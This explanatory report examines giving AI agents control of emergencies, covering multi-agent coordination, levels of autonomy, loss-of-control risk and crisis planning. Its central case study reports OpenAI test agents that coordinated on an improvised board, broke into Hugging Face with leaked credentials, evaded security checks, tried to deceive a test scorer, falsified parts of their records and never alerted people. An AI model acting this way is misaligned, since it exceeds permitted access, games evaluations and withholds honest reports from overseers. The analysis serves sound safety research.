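# Giving AI systems control in emergencies: coordination across many machines, autonomous crisis response, and the risks to control and accountability

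## What does it mean to give an AI system control of an emergency?

An AI system has control of an emergency when it can choose how to respond to an unfolding harm, such as a cyberattack, a blackout or a flood, and carry out that response without waiting for a person to approve each step. Machines have long had limited control of this kind. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second without an engineer's approval, but it follows one fixed rule about one line. Newer AI systems can plan their own steps and act on many machines together, and an operator could connect one to electricity, hospital care and communications at once.

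The basic unit of such a system is the agent, an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. The loop allows an agent to change course when a step fails. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and may include checkpoints where the agent has to wait for approval. An agent's independence therefore depends partly on how somebody chose to set it up, and the same model can require approval in one installation and run unsupervised in another.

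### An invented regional emergency

In a fictional example, malware gets into a regional power company, a hospital group and the cloud provider that rents computers to both. The power company uses these computers to plan electricity flows, and the hospitals use them to store patient records. The three organisations have agreed in advance to install an AI responder that is allowed to isolate infected machines, shift electricity between districts and redirect ambulances. At two in the morning, it detects that files on forty machines are becoming unreadable.

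The available measures interfere with one another. Disconnecting an infected server stops the malware there but also takes patient records offline. Sending extra electricity to a hospital takes power from another district, where people may be running ventilators at home. Ambulances turned away from one emergency department go to another, which may be short of beds and may depend on the same failing network.

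### Reach, planning and authority to act

Controlling this emergency involves three powers. The first is multi-host coordination, which means directing work on many hosts (physical or virtual machines that run software) towards one goal. This can be done by a single agent or by many agents that communicate. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. It might send a worker agent to each of several hundred servers to look for the malware. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry contacts in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

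Ecosystem-scale strategic reasoning is planning that takes in a whole network of interacting organisations, markets or infrastructures and how each will react. In the region, a good plan would anticipate that the cloud provider's other customers will rush to spare machines once word of the outage gets around, and so use up the capacity that the hospitals need for their recovery. Autonomous crisis response means detecting an emergency, choosing measures and carrying them out without a person approving each step. It concerns the authority to act, and a fairly stupid system can have it. (The three names are descriptive; laws and company policies deal with the same powers under other headings, such as critical infrastructure or cyber capability.)

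Each of these powers is limited on its own. A system that can control many machines but cannot plan is a fast tool that people still have to direct. A system that plans for the whole region but controls nothing can only produce a plan, which people can read and disagree with. The relay acts on its own, but only on one line. When one system has all three powers, a single misjudgement about the region can lead it to shut down servers, black out streets and reroute ambulances before anyone has read its reasoning.

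Ordinary safety testing is poorly suited to this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that developers' danger thresholds usually concern single capabilities, and that researchers have no agreed way to account for several that compound. Similarly, Reid and colleagues stress that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe system. A formula in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) shows how risk grows with the number of agents. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of acting outside its limits during a job, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a hundred agents at 1% each, that is about 63%.

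However, copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose all hundred agents share the same flaw, and the same conditions trigger it in each. The chance that any of them oversteps is then still 1%, but if one does, they all do. This is called correlated failure, in which many parts fail at once because they share a model, an instruction or a flaw. It may well be worse for a hospital than independent failures, because no working part of the system is left to take over.

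### Capability, access and authority

Whether the responder can cut power to a district depends on its capability (what it can do), its access (what it is connected to) and its authority (what it is allowed to decide). *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the last two affordances and permissions. In its social media example, an AI system may be able to reach and read a site but have no permission to post, or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site. In the region, a model might be capable of operating the power company's switches but unable to do so because no network path leads to them.

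Leaving out a connection stops an action more reliably than withholding permission, at least where the permission is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Bouke expresses the chance that an agent oversteps at a given moment as the chance that it attempts something out of bounds, multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Halving either factor halves the risk, and whoever runs the installation mostly controls the second. In 20 of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke audited, the surroundings allowed the out-of-bounds effect. That share probably overstates the role of the surroundings a little, since blocked attempts are less likely to be reported publicly. Bouke also cautions that the factors influence each other, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what it finds open.

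*The Loss of Control Playbook* repeats the usual security advice to grant only the access and permissions that a task requires. This advice is hard to follow in emergencies because nobody knows the task beforehand. Engineers cannot easily connect an AI system to a hospital network while the network is failing, so the system needs access before the emergency starts. Its authority to act, however, can stay off until a specified trigger occurs. The organisations can decide in advance what that trigger is, which measures the system may take, where, and for how long.

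An AI system also needs someone to give it authority. Reid and colleagues call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its principal, and they sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share an agreed framework, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The regional responder needs a shared framework because the power company can authorise it to shift electricity but cannot give it any rights over the hospitals' servers. If the malware takes orders from a computer abroad, no agreement among the three organisations gives the responder authority over that computer.

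### The steps of an emergency

An emergency passes through a sequence of steps, and an organisation can hand over any one of them and keep the rest.

| Step | What it settles | In the invented region |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether something is wrong | Files turn unreadable on forty machines |
| Diagnose | What it is and how far it has spread | Malware, or a software update that went badly |
| Declare | Whether exceptional powers now apply | The agreement among the three organisations takes effect |
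| Decide | Which measures to take, in what order and at whose cost | Isolate the record servers now, or after nurses have printed the medication lists |
| Act | Whether the measures happen | Commands go to servers, switches and ambulance dispatch |
| Stand down | Whether the emergency is over | Servers reconnect and the responder loses its extra powers |

The hospital group might let the responder detect and diagnose the problem, have a duty manager declare the emergency, and limit the responder to a short list of actions. Another organisation might have human analysts study the malware and use software to carry out their orders on every machine at once.

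Emergency authority consists of three separate rights: to declare an emergency, to take exceptional measures during it, and to declare it over. The first and third determine when exceptional powers begin and end, so a system that holds all three rights can widen its own powers through a false alarm and keep them for as long as its sensors report danger. Giving a person the right to declare an emergency helps only if that person has a standard to apply, and one important kind of emergency lacks such a standard. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping control should trigger an emergency response.

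### Degrees of delegation

Handing over a step is also a matter of degree. Engineers have worked on this since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, a history that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces up to present-day AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made an important refinement. It separates four functions that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it) and gives each its own level, so a system may be highly automated in analysis but barely automated in action. These functions correspond roughly to detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting. The model does not treat declaring and standing down as separate functions.

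For emergencies, four degrees of control capture most of what matters in the ten levels. Suppose the hospitals' record server may need to be isolated. A system that only advises recommends isolating it, and a technician decides whether to do so. A system that acts after approval prepares the command and waits for a person to approve it. A system that acts unless vetoed announces that it will isolate the server, allows perhaps two minutes for an objection, and goes ahead if there is none. A system that acts alone isolates the server and may or may not report it afterwards.

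Approval and veto rules differ more than they seem to, because they have opposite results when nobody answers. The server stays connected under an approval rule but is disconnected under a veto rule. Getting no answer is quite likely at two in the morning, and if no one is at the desk to veto an action, the system is in effect acting alone. Approval can also become a formality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines its levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, raises the question of how designers can keep people at the approver level from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. At the observer level, users have only activity logs and an emergency off switch. A switch alone provides only part of human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, overrule it and stop it in time to matter.

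The degrees also show why "autonomous" is a poor description of a whole system. Six steps at four degrees each give 4,096 possible arrangements, many of which make no sense, and the machine acts alone throughout in only one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, repeats the assessment that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Even if that is right, an agent that acts alone on a single step can be dangerous to a hospital if that step is cutting off patient records. Automation also changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman and colleagues observed. A technician who used to trace faults by hand, for example, now has to judge a machine's account of them.

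### The responder and the cause

An AI system can cause an emergency as well as respond to one. Somani and colleagues study emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system adequately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, which showed that an agent can cause a real incident. Loss of control here means a state in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses.

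An AI system that responds to emergencies can also cause one. Suppose the unreadable files in the region come from a botched software update. The responder mistakes the problem for malware and isolates the affected servers. Programs that relied on those servers begin to fail, and the responder treats the new failures as a sign that the malware is spreading, so it isolates more servers. By dawn the hospitals have a serious emergency caused entirely by the responder. An attacker who seized the responder's credentials could do the same on purpose. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work once an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A regional responder has such control from its first day because its owners gave it that control to deal with emergencies.

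A runaway response also raises the question of who is accountable. Accountability exists when an identifiable person or organization can be made to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The power company, the hospital group, the cloud provider and the developer of the responder could each blame one of the others.

### Why anyone would delegate

The case for delegation is strong and rests mainly on speed. If an infection doubles every T minutes and a decision takes D minutes, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) while people deliberate. If the malware in the region doubles every five minutes, forty infected machines become 2,560 during a half-hour telephone conference, but only about 46 if the responder acts within one minute. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of machines to infect, but that doesn't help a hospital whose machines are already infected.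 Waiting for a person is also a decision, and it can lead to patients' deaths.

People also have limited attention. An official who must approve several hundred isolation commands one at a time will either fall behind or stop reading them. Reid and colleagues note that failures among agents can cascade faster than a human can intervene, and conclude that oversight has to shift towards operational guardrails and controls that work at scale. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) prioritises prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread rapidly.

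An automated responder's mistakes also spread at machine speed, so much depends on whether a measure can be undone. Losing a server for twenty minutes is usually a nuisance, but an extra twenty minutes in an ambulance may kill a patient. For consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and options for human takeover, rollback and shutdown. An attack on power and hospitals calls for both a fast response and these safeguards, since it spreads quickly and some of the damage is permanent. If minutes count, people have to make many of the decisions in advance, when they write the limits on what the system may do.

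## How well can AI systems coordinate across many machines?

AI agents have already coordinated an attack across many machines. About 700 of them took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. In controlled experiments, however, a team of agents often does worse than a single agent with the same computing budget. An AI system responding to an emergency would need to do more than the attackers or the experimental teams did, because it would have to keep hundreds of machines in a safe and consistent state while some of them were failing.

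### Orchestrators and shared message spaces

Agents can work under an orchestrator, or they can post requests and findings in a shared store and pick up whatever is useful to them. Suppose the malware in the invented region could be on any of 400 servers. An orchestrator might assign 20 servers to each of 20 workers and decide from their reports which servers to isolate. With a shared store, each worker would claim servers from a common list, and the first to identify the malware could post a description to help the other 19 search for it.

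Direct messages between all agents quickly become unmanageable as a group grows. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. An orchestrator needs only n connections, but it has to read n reports, and its delays and errors affect the whole group. A shared store also needs n connections and keeps working when any one agent stops, but each agent has to find the few useful messages among everything the others have posted.

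*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor performance of large groups to this reading burden, to useful information getting lost among posts of unknown quality, and to fragility when agents fail. The researchers built a shared store in which agents can link a message to earlier ones, search messages by content and open them by address. With equal computing budgets, this system outperformed one with a coordinator and one in which all agents debate each other. Its performance continued to improve in groups of up to 128 agents, and it tolerated the loss of agents midway. The developers tested their own system, so other researchers still need to repeat the tests.

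Agents can also coordinate through a shared store, which works as a common memory. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared medium "stigmergy". Termites, for example, build a nest by responding to what other termites have deposited. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can coordinate this way through a store they can write to, even when nobody has asked them to collaborate or told them that the store is shared. An organisation that counts only the official message channels may therefore underestimate how well its agents can communicate.

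### Lost hosts, old information and conflicting commands

An orchestrator cannot distinguish a crashed worker from a slow one by silence alone. Workers therefore usually send heartbeats, which are short messages at regular intervals, and the orchestrator reassigns a worker's job after several missed heartbeats. If the first worker had only lost its network connection, two workers may end up doing the same job. Isolating a server twice does no harm, but transferring ten megawatts to a hospital twice transfers twenty. It is safer for the command to specify the final state, in this case ten megawatts above the hospital's original supply, so that repeating it changes nothing.

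A worker that has been out of contact may act on old information. For example, it might reconnect and carry out an order to isolate a server that technicians have since cleaned and put back into use. Engineers can give orders an expiry time, or have the worker check that nothing has changed before it acts. Some experiments include a similar delay in messages. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of distributed coordination, all agents act simultaneously in rounds, and each message becomes visible only in the round after it is written.

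Even agents with accurate information can give conflicting commands. One may start copying patient records from a server just as another disconnects it. A simple rule makes one agent the owner of each server and lets only the owner change it. But if the owner crashes, no other agent can change the server, so the group also needs a rule for taking over. Database engineers have used such rules for decades and normally enforce them in software. The agents in the July intrusion made up similar rules as they went along and had little ability to enforce them.

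### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) but gave them access to a shared internal server for installing software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

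Agents had been leaving each other messages since before the test. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes added their own. Heavy agent traffic knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

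OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed were among these 198. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents would see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

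The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had no such check, so the flags would have passed. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the nonexistent check instead of submitting the flags. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a proposition that agents state and act on, without claiming that they are convinced of it. In that sense, the whole project was based on a false belief that the agents had passed on to each other.

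Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, and the agents searched it for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. After another agent repeated this and posted its results, the share of active board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

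That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve customers. OpenAI found that its agents eventually executed code on 41 production workers (machines that process datasets), took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also got around network restrictions and automated security checks at both companies.

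At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. It received the founder's notes and started handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a task that originated with this coordinator.

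Even so, no single agent was in charge. The largest coordinator played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents assigned the attackers to separate "lanes". An automated count by Wijk and colleagues suggests that giving orders was a small part of the traffic, with 3,810 messages about coordination and 37,386 that shared information or ideas. Temporary orchestrators appeared in the agents' shared message space. Simon calls this an emergent hierarchy, but one without stable ranks or enforceable commands.

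The agents marked messages with words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup, but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to restoring the file, and restored it after receiving no veto. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the restored file unchanged. A database engineer would consider this a sound way to recover from a lost host.

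The same conventions often failed. One agent announced a higher-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. The silence was weak evidence of agreement, because agents busy with other work may not have read the announcement. Another agent issued a HOLD on a code repository and later found that somebody had overwritten it.

Identity was another weak point, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then started signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages in total. However, one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures also didn't show whether a sender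 had authority, because nothing tied names to approved roles. A hospital would need proof both that a shutdown order came from a particular sender and that the sender had the right to give it.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could crash them. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that it had crashed and warned each other not to repeat the test. An agent working alone could not have learned this, because it would have crashed. An emergency responder could use the same method by reconnecting one cleaned server to see whether the malware returns. But the July volunteers were mainly risking their own test results, while a responder would need a hospital's agreement before risking its server.

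The group was also bad at some kinds of reasoning. When the agents' sandboxes began to reset unexpectedly, one agent announced on very little evidence that the resets were periodic and told others to prepare for the next. The prediction failed and other agents quickly rejected it. No agent built an automatic heartbeat to record when resets happened until after larger waves of them. Simon argues that a group's ability to coordinate, the accuracy of its shared beliefs and its respect for the limits of its authority can vary independently, as they did among the July agents. Some of them adopted cryptographic signatures while the group was still using an unauthorised intrusion to pursue a scorer that did not work as they thought.

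Simon compares the intrusion with another OpenAI case that began in May. Agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access found a way to edit a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made around 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. This second case makes it harder to dismiss the July board as a one-off, but the two cases are not independent evidence because both groups of agents came from the same company and shared a development background.

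### Motives, refusals and missing safeguards

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Each agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in task solutions or records of other runs. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, shared incentives explain more of the attack than obedience to a leader does. The agents had similar tasks and the same mistaken idea of the scorer, so the same target looked useful to most of them.

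Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Refusals were rare. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but went on investigating with stolen credentials. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. A group convention can therefore restrain agents as well as organise them, but in this case it prevented only the email and the intrusion continued. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did so.

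OpenAI also ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

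That figure is preliminary and comes from the company whose products it concerns. Still, the same models plausibly behave much better with ordinary safeguards, and a large group of agents will not necessarily turn to hacking. But a low rate per agent is only slightly reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of them. A hundredth of 700 attackers is still seven, and in July a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

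OpenAI trains its leading models to split work among a small number of subagents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that the models generalised from this training to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The July agents had therefore practised working together, which helps explain their cooperation and makes it easier for another developer to reproduce by accident.

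### How much the investigators could see

The break-in is well established, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and details from the two companies' investigations matched. The account of how the agents organised themselves is less certain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. They state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

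The investigators' understanding also depended on which data OpenAI gave them. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, although some agents had falsified small parts of their records. The investigators could not run the research model themselves to see how it behaved under other conditions.

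There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. Claims about sophisticated teamwork therefore deserve more caution than the timeline or the list of compromised machines, for which OpenAI had its own system records.

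The investigation itself used authorised coordination between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often managed large nested trees of subagents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made the investigation possible in the time available. But the analysis agents also made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. A large team of agents can write reports faster than anyone can check them, so officials in a crisis centre would also have difficulty catching errors, and they would have far less time to do it.

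### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, the workers did not communicate and a final step joined their answers. The other three teams used an orchestrator, discussion among equals, or a mixture of the two. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same, so that a team could not score higher simply by doing more work.

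| Team structure | Financial analysis | Minecraft crafting | Software repair | Coordination overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% | 58% |
| Orchestrator | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% | 285% |
| Discussion among equals | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% | 263% |
| Orchestrator and discussion | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% | 515% |

The first three columns of results show the change in success relative to a single agent. The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and teams, but was large on particular tasks. Financial analysis improved because agents could examine company filings, news and operations separately and then combine what they found. Crafting got worse because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent completes three steps: it looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the object. A team assigned one agent to research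 the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages.

Emergencies include both tasks that can be divided among agents and tasks that must be done in sequence. Searching 400 servers for malware divides easily, since what happens on one server rarely affects how to search the next. Restoring electricity after a blackout must follow a strict order, because each generator and line that comes back changes what the grid can handle. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest using many agents for the search and one planner for the restoration. They also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, teams may be worth using on fewer tasks.

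The study's most dramatic number is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator only 4.4 times. This does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The measure estimates, from the text that agents produce, how much extra work arises from failures of coordination. A plainer measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

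error ratio = (1 − team success rate) / (1 − single-agent success rate)

This ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Even for independent teams in Minecraft, the worst pairing in the study, success rates of 17.0% and 56.8% mean failure rates of 83.0% and 43.2%, a ratio of about 1.9. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the 17-fold measure no longer helped to predict performance. An orchestrator plausibly catches some mistakes, but the study does not show that it makes a team several times more reliable.

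These teams had at most four agents, and the newest models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Coordination got harder in experiments with larger groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents cut the efficiency per agent from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini, though total output still generally rose for competent models. *Silo-Bench* tested groups of 2 to 100 agents and found that the models mostly failed to coordinate in groups of 50 or 100. It ran each configuration only once, so small differences between its scores could be due to chance.

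### From attack to emergency response

How could 700 agents break into a company if models struggle to coordinate groups of 50? Part of the answer is that newer models with very large budgets did the hacking. The task was also forgiving. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a way in. The probability that at least one of 700 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%, and the successful agent can post its method for the rest to copy. Crashed agents, duplicated work and bad ideas cost little. Cleaning up an infection is harder because every machine counts. If a responder cleans each of 40 infected machines correctly with 99% probability, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, and one missed machine can start the infection again. (Copies of one model would not really be independent, but the contrast remains.)

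The July intrusion is good evidence that agents can find each other, share tools, divide up a search and replace members that drop out, all against live systems. Simulated networks, where researchers often test hacking skills, can leave out security staff who fight back, customers who depend on the machines and equipment that doesn't work as documented. But researchers can repeat a simulated attack under different conditions. The July intrusion happened once, with no comparison group, and nobody can rerun it to see whether 100 agents or a single persistent one would have got as far.

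The evidence is much thinner for the abilities that a regional responder needs most. None of these studies tests whether agents can keep hospital, power and cloud systems consistent while connections fail, or across owners who have given them different permissions. The July agents recovered from silent teammates and sometimes obeyed a veto, but they also overwrote each other's work and treated 40 seconds of silence as approval. A power company could not safely rely on agents to invent coordination rules during a blackout. It would need software that rejects expired orders, checks who sent each command and prevents two agents from changing the same switch at once. It would also have to test that software with some hosts disconnected.

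## Can AI systems plan for a whole network of institutions in a crisis?

There is no good evidence yet that AI models can plan reliably for a network of hospitals, power companies and emergency services. They can reason fluently about a crisis with several actors, and in simulations they often predict an opponent's next move well. But their choices in simulated crises change when someone adds a deadline, switches the language of the prompt or repeats the question.

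Ecosystem-scale strategic reasoning consists of several abilities that researchers can test separately. A planner has to model what each of many actors wants, knows and can do. It has to predict how they will react to a measure and what those reactions will cause, known as second-order effects. It also has to plan under uncertainty and revise the plan as events unfold. All of this gets harder quickly as the network grows. If each institution can choose among four measures, three institutions can produce 64 combinations and ten can produce over a million.

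### A worked example

In the invented region, malware has reached the cloud computers that the power company shares with the hospital group. The group's main hospital, North, keeps its patient records on those computers. South, an independent hospital across town, has its own system. The power company wants to isolate the infected machines at once, but nurses at North need 30 minutes to print medication lists before the records go offline.

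One unit of harm is an hour's delay in one patient's care, or any loss that people would consider equally bad. The power company suffers 2 units if it isolates at once and 6 if it waits, because the malware reaches more of its machines. Without the lists, North suffers 10 units if it keeps accepting emergency patients and 3 if it turns ambulances away. With the lists, it suffers 2 if it keeps accepting them.

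Twelve ambulances an hour bring patients to the two hospitals, and South can admit eight patients an hour. If North turns ambulances away, all 12 go to South and the queue there grows by four patients an hour. After three hours, 12 patients are waiting. The queue has averaged six patients over those three hours, so patients have waited a combined 18 hours.

| Plan | Power company | North | South | Total harm |
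|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once, North turns ambulances away | 2 | 3 | 18 | 23 |
| Isolate at once, North stays open | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait 30 minutes, North turns ambulances away | 6 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| Wait 30 minutes, North stays open | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The power company always suffers less harm if it isolates at once. North then does better by turning ambulances away. When both do what is best for themselves, the total harm is 23, almost three times what it would be if the power company waited. Waiting adds 4 units to the power company's harm and reduces the two hospitals' harm by 19. South bears most of the harm in the worst outcomes, although it isn't one of the three organisations that installed the responder.

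The crowding at South is a second-order effect. The power company doesn't redirect ambulances, so a planner that considers only servers and electricity will miss the crowding. Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that automation ties separate operations more closely together, so a local error can spread before people notice it. The article is about military systems and offers theory without data, but a responder that controls both servers and ambulance dispatch would create this kind of link.

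Uncertainty can change the best plan. Suppose the malware might be a fast-spreading type, in which case waiting would cost the power company 40 units instead of 6. If the probability of the fast type is p, the expected harm from waiting while North stays open is

8(1 − p) + 42p = 8 + 34p

Isolating at once with North open causes a loss of 12 in either case, so waiting is better only if p is below about 12%. A responder that puts p at 10% should wait. Ten minutes later, it might find new infections that are three times as likely with the fast type as with the slow one. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 25%, and the responder should isolate the machines without waiting for the remaining lists. A test that checks only the opening plan would not show whether a system can revise its plan when new evidence arrives.

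### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the behaviour of the people who read it. Suppose 12 ambulances an hour would go to South without a warning, but dispatchers send one elsewhere for every two in the forecast. If the responder forecasts f arrivals, 12 − f/2 ambulances arrive. If it forecasts 12, only six arrive, so the forecast looks badly wrong even though the warning worked. Only a forecast of eight matches the number that arrive. To find that number, the responder has to know how dispatchers react as well as how many people are ill.

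A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If the responder warns that the cloud provider is running out of spare machines, customers may rush to reserve them and cause the shortage. Ordinary accuracy scores are therefore misleading when people act on forecasts, because they penalise a warning that prevented harm and reward one that started a panic. Vuletić describes a related problem with shared displays. Once an AI system has labelled ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement, officers at several levels may take the label as their starting point before anyone has explored other explanations.

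*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, distinguishes four kinds of question that a strategist may have to answer:

- What will happen if the current trend continues?
- What will happen if we take a familiar action?
- What would happen if we did something we have never tried?
- What new understanding of the situation would make a desired outcome possible?

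The essay builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. Past data can often answer questions about trends. But an emergency planner must at least know what its own actions will cause, and in a new kind of emergency it has few past cases to learn from.

### Forecasting and strategy tasks

AI predicts best when it has a long record to learn from. In the special issue, Kumar and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on historical data could outperform human decision makers on company acquisitions, judged by stock market reactions. Acquisitions are common and the market responds within days, but a model would have little data on combined attacks on a region's power and hospitals, which might happen once in a generation.

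The evidence on harder strategic tasks is mixed. Allen and McDonald tested language models in business simulations where decisions were hard to reverse and feedback came late. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that the models had improved impressively overall, but that the most advanced ones had become worse at managing uncertainty. The simulations did not include real competition among several players, and the models did not act as agents.

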